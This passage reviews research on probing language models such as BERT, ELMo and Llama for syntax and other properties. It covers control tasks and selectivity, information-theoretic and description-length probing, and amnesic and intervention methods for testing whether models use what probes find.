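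Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths. The choice of examples therefore can't produce every order, but it can easily change a particular task's place.

Kunz and Kuhlmann found that a word's immediate neighbours were easiest to recover at layers 2 and 3 of BERT-base, and words two or three places away at layers 5 and 6. Tagging a part of speech mostly requires the word and its neighbours, while parsing and coreference require more of the sentence. The layers could therefore appear in pipeline order merely because later layers gather context from further away.

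The layers where a probe finds information for a task can also depend on the annotation scheme. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) compared three schemes for semantic roles on the same sentences, using a multilingual BERT. PropBank uses numbered roles such as A1, whereas VerbNet and FrameNet tie roles more closely to the meaning of the verb. FrameNet has specific roles such as Buyer and Seller. For the verb's vector, the English PropBank probe relied on the same layers as a probe for dependency relations, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on lower layers, which encode the identity of the word itself. The results for the German PropBank labels, which descend from a FrameNet-style corpus, resembled those for FrameNet. Kuznetsov and Gurevych still found a broad progression from words to sentence meaning, but the position of semantic roles within it varied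 with the scheme. Hewitt and Liang's finding that probes can memorise individual words is another reason for caution when comparing layers.

### Tree-building and newer models

Someya and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, applied the expected layer to structural probes. They compared parts of one tree rather than different tasks, using the share of correct edges (UUAS) as the score. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", they separated the links inside phrases, such as "positive reviews", from the links between "received" and its direct dependents. They trained and tested the probes on 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia.

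In both sizes of BERT, links inside phrases had a lower expected layer than links to the main verb, as if the network built the phrases first and then joined them. In GPT-2, which reads from left to right, the two kinds of link emerged at about the same depth. Links to the main verb also tend to span more words, so the pattern in BERT may again partly reflect distance.

Someya and colleagues then asked whether timing matters for subject-verb agreement. They tested whether BERT preferred "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" to the same sentence with "avoids". The links to the main verb tended to form too early when BERT-base failed and too late when BERT-large failed. They infer that there is a best range of layers for forming these links. The evidence is thin because the two models made only 16 and 17 errors in 1,000 sentences each.

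Work on larger models has confirmed some of the earlier findings. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. Linear probes recovered the dictionary form best in the earliest layers, and in one model their accuracy fell from about 90% to 30% by the last layer. The accuracy of an MLP probe fell less, so the later layers still held some information that a linear probe couldn't extract. In English, the probes recovered inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer. A grammatical property can therefore be easy to extract throughout a network, rather than only at a particular stage.

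Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, examined DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, without training a probe. They paired sentences that had the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They checked whether sentences with similar vectors had partners whose vectors were also similar. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the match was above 0.7 at every layer when they kept the words in order. For paraphrases, which share a meaning but differ in wording and structure, the match was low in the early layers, high in the central ones and clearly lower again only at the very last layer.

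Acevedo and colleagues regard this as partial confirmation of the pipeline, since meaning emerges later than syntax but syntax does not fade when meaning emerges. But their measure of syntax is coarse. Two sentences can match in their parts of speech before the model has computed any connections between the words, so the high scores in the early layers may reflect tagging more than parsing.

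## Checking what a good score shows

Before concluding from a high score that the embeddings encode grammar, a researcher has to find out how much of that score the probe could have achieved by memorising the usual answer for each word.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a task where the only thing to learn is which answer goes with each word. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, so "chef" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by identifying the word from its vector and recalling its tag from training. For words that did not occur in training, it has to guess.

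They trained the same kind of probe on the real task and on this control task, and took the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

Their other linguistic task was to identify each word's head. In the control version, each word type was randomly assigned one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. If "chef" was assigned the third rule, its head in the chef sentence would be "food". The simplest probe for this task was bilinear. It scores each candidate head *j* for word *i* as *hⱼ*ᵀ*Ahᵢ*, where *A* is a learned matrix, and picks the candidate with the highest score.

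The table gives results for ELMo's first contextual layer. Dropout and weight decay restrain a probe during training. Dropout randomly sets some of the numbers to zero, and weight decay penalises large weights.

| Task | Probe | Linguistic task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
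| Parts of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear, dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random tags. On dependency edges, it scored slightly higher with the meaningless rules than with the real heads. This shows that the MLP could have reached a similar score without finding any syntax, but doesn't prove that it found none. Even after tuning for selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers found more edges than the bilinear probe (92.8% against 91.0%), and Hewitt and Liang suggest that a bilinear function can't extract everything ELMo encodes about trees. The selectivities for the two tasks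 can't be compared, because guessing one of three rules is easier than guessing one of 45 tags.

Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer worked well for tagging, since ten hidden units leave little room to tell thousands of words apart. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also helped with tagging, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorize a long list of arbitrary answers. On dependency edges, however, training on fewer sentences made the probes much less accurate, and weight decay worked better. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did little for the MLPs.

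Control tasks also complicate comparisons between layers. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% from the second, but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and use its identity as a shortcut. If they are right, the first layer's small lead in accuracy is weak evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

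But the second layer's higher selectivity doesn't show that it represents grammar better either. Its accuracy was 0.6 points lower on real tags and 6.0 points lower on random tags, so the whole advantage comes from words being harder to identify from that layer. The advantage also disappeared when the bilinear probe predicted dependency edges, where selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second. The claim that BERT's layers follow the order of a language-processing pipeline also relies on differences in score between layers, so the same doubt applies to it.

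Selectivity is most useful alongside a baseline. An MLP probe tagged parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy from the untrained network Proj0 and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone showed no benefit from training. Selectivity was 1.6 for Proj0 and 8.8 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity when it used the untrained network.

Hewitt and Liang did not run control tasks on the structural probe, and Hewitt and Manning had relied on baselines such as Proj0. Edge probing also appeared before control tasks existed, and its two-layer MLP resembles the probes that memorised most. However, its context-free baseline partly guards against memorisation. A context-free vector identifies a word at least as clearly as a contextual one does, so memorising single words can't easily explain a gain over that baseline.

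### The dispute over simple probes

If powerful probes memorise, the obvious response is to use simple ones. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label *T* and a vector *R*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before one sees the vector, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers can't calculate the second term directly, but a probe's errors give an upper limit for it. A poor probe makes the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, so the vector looks less informative. The best estimate therefore comes from the most accurate probe, even if that probe is complex.

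BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so they can't contain any information about the parse that the sentence lacks. They also lose none, under the mild assumption that no two sentences produce the same vectors. The embeddings of a sentence therefore contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would then reveal facts about the language and nothing about BERT. An untrained network with distinct vectors for every sentence would preserve just as much information, so the amount of information can't measure what a model has learned.

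"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" recommends measuring the gain over context-free vectors, which is how much more uncertainty about a linguistic property the contextual embedding removes. The paper compares multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in eleven languages. Each estimate comes from the best of 50 trained MLPs.

For English dependency labels, the initial uncertainty was 4.48 bits. FastText reduced it to 1.00 bit and BERT to 0.45 bits, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.55 bits, or 12% of the initial uncertainty. English had the largest gain of any language, and five languages had gains below 5%. On parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 9%.

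Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does. But the word alone can resolve most of the 4.48 bits of uncertainty. BERT removed more than half of the 1.00 bit that fastText left in English, which makes its contribution look much larger. Some part-of-speech estimates were also negative, although in theory a contextual embedding can't contain less information than the word. The probes had too little data to extract everything, so even these scores partly reflect how easy the information was to learn.

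Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. Control tasks also remove ambiguity, because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always gets the same tag.

The two sides interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. They suspected that it had combined separate signs of a plural and a name into a distinction that ELMo might not make. Pimentel and colleagues considered the MLP less misleading because it was still the more accurate probe overall. That argument is weak here, since the MLP's lead on parts of speech was only 0.1 points.

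Pimentel and colleagues concede that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease. Voita and Titov had proposed one that year based on description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first batch of labels uncompressed, and both train the same probe on it. They use the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send.

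Sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes about 5.5 bits without a probe. If a probe gives the right tag a probability of 0.9, sending it takes only 0.15 bits. Suppose a probe reaches this level after 100 words with one set of vectors and after 1,000 words with another, and every earlier tag takes the full 5.5 bits. Sending 2,000 tags would then take about 840 bits with the first set and 5,640 with the second, although the final accuracy is the same.

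Voita and Titov applied the measure to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks. The real tags took far fewer bits to encode than the random ones, even with probes that were about equally accurate on both. The bit counts also depended less on probe size than accuracy did.

Pimentel and colleagues ask how much information a probe could extract with unlimited data and complexity, while description length measures how hard it is to extract. Difficulty is the better guide to what a language model has learned, because the model's later layers also have limited computation for using the information.

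### Testing whether the model uses the property

Information that is easy to extract from a model may play no part in its predictions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this in 2021 with networks trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They chose the training data so that a property such as verb tense could not help with this task. Probes still recovered the property from the trained networks with accuracy well above chance, partly because the word vectors the networks started from already encoded it.

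In the same year, Elazar and colleagues tested directly whether BERT uses a property, with a method called amnesic probing. It removes the property from BERT's vectors and checks whether BERT gets worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than chance. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Removing parts of speech hurt BERT's predictions far more than the control did, while removing phrase boundaries did almost no damage, even though probes could detect them well. Across the properties they tested, a high probe score did not predict a large drop in performance when the property was removed.

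Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) applied this kind of test to syntactic trees. They used sentences with two possible parses, such as "The chef saw the waiter and the guest ___ tired", where the missing word is "was" if only the guest is tired and "were" if the chef saw that both were tired. They adjusted BERT's embeddings in small steps until a probe for tree distance gave the parse they had chosen, then ran the rest of the model on the altered embeddings. In some of the BERT-based models they tested, the predictions moved towards the word that fitted the chosen parse.

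This is the most direct evidence that a language model uses something like the distances Hewitt and Manning found. It doesn't show how much BERT relies on them in ordinary sentences, and the altered embeddings may be unlike any that BERT produces on its own. The lack of an effect in other models is also hard to interpret. In 2022, the same researchers found that models store syntactic information redundantly, so an intervention can change one copy while the model uses another.

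Deleting only the single direction that a probe has found, a common shortcut, has the same problem. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains this with a vector (*y*, *y*), which contains the same answer twice. If a probe reads the first number, deleting that number gives (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the answer from the second. If the model's performance then collapses, it was using the first copy, and if nothing changes, it may have been using the second. The information is still there in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

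Jiang tested this mainly on small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. After deleting one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

Deleting many directions, as in amnesic probing, reduced accuracy far more than deleting one. On the odd-or-even task and a task about reordering objects, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy. Deleting up to 100 removed between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while random deletions of the same size removed at most 4%. On bracket depth, the closest of these tasks to syntax, deleting 100 random directions also greatly reduced accuracy. Deleting 32 targeted directions removed 83% of a small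 transformer's above-chance accuracy, while deleting 32 random ones removed 4%.

Even these larger deletions remove only what a linear probe can detect. In most of the tests on larger pretrained models, Jiang ran out of directions to delete before the probes fell to chance. One small network still solved the odd-or-even task as well as before, although linear probes could no longer find the answer in the layer, so it may have used a nonlinear encoding. Jiang recommends training a new probe after every deletion to check whether it worked, which takes little effort.

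### Control tasks in recent research

Control tasks are now routine in work on grammar. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used selectivity instead of raw accuracy to track when parts of speech and dependency relations become readable during a model's training. Other researchers have adapted control tasks to properties for which memorising words is not the main danger.

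Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They copied the vector from one point in the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it now answered correctly. They then used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the vector. Given one successful and one unsuccessful vector, the probe ranked the successful one higher 84% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 80% for Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over 25 tasks. Guessing would give 50%.

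The probe might have learned only where in the reasoning a vector came from, since vectors from earlier points are more often labeled as successes. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test this. The first gave every vector at a given position the same random label. The second shuffled the real labels among the vectors at each position, which preserved the success rate there but broke the link between labels and individual vectors. The real probes beat the first control by about 20 percentage points on average and the second by 26 to 28, so position explains only part of their performance. The exception was Qwen on questions about causes, where the probe scored 52%, slightly worse than the first control.

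In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a control task prevented six false positives. Nadaf trained MLP probes to read the answers to simple questions from six models, and counted a probe as right if the answer was among its top ten guesses. The probes succeeded 82% to 88% of the time for the colours of objects. They succeeded 88% to 99% of the time when Nadaf paired the objects with randomly shuffled colours, so the original scores were not strong evidence that the models encode colour.

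The test objects had not appeared in training, so the probes could not have memorised their colours. But there are only a few common colours, so a probe that always lists them will usually include the right one. The control shows that these scores are no evidence of colour information, though a stricter measure than ten guesses might still detect it. The same check supported other results, such as those for the first letter of a word, where a probe on one model scored 91% and its control 35%.

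Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, decided that control tasks did not suit their experiment. They trained linear probes to read how many times a letter occurs in a word, and got accuracies above 80% at most layers from models that could hardly count letters when asked. They argue that memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because no word in the test set appeared in training. A control task with random answers would show little, since nothing a probe learned from the training words could help with new ones. They also used equal numbers of words for each count, which rules out the kind of shortcut that Nadaf found.

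The evidence is strongest for the probes on single word pieces, where no piece appeared in both training and test. The whole-word probes were tested on new words, but those words could share pieces with the training words. If a model splits off "ness" as a piece, a probe trained on "kindness" could learn that this ending usually means at least two occurrences of "s", and apply that to "darkness" without using the spelling of the whole word. A control that gave each final piece a random count would measure how much this shortcut contributes to the score.
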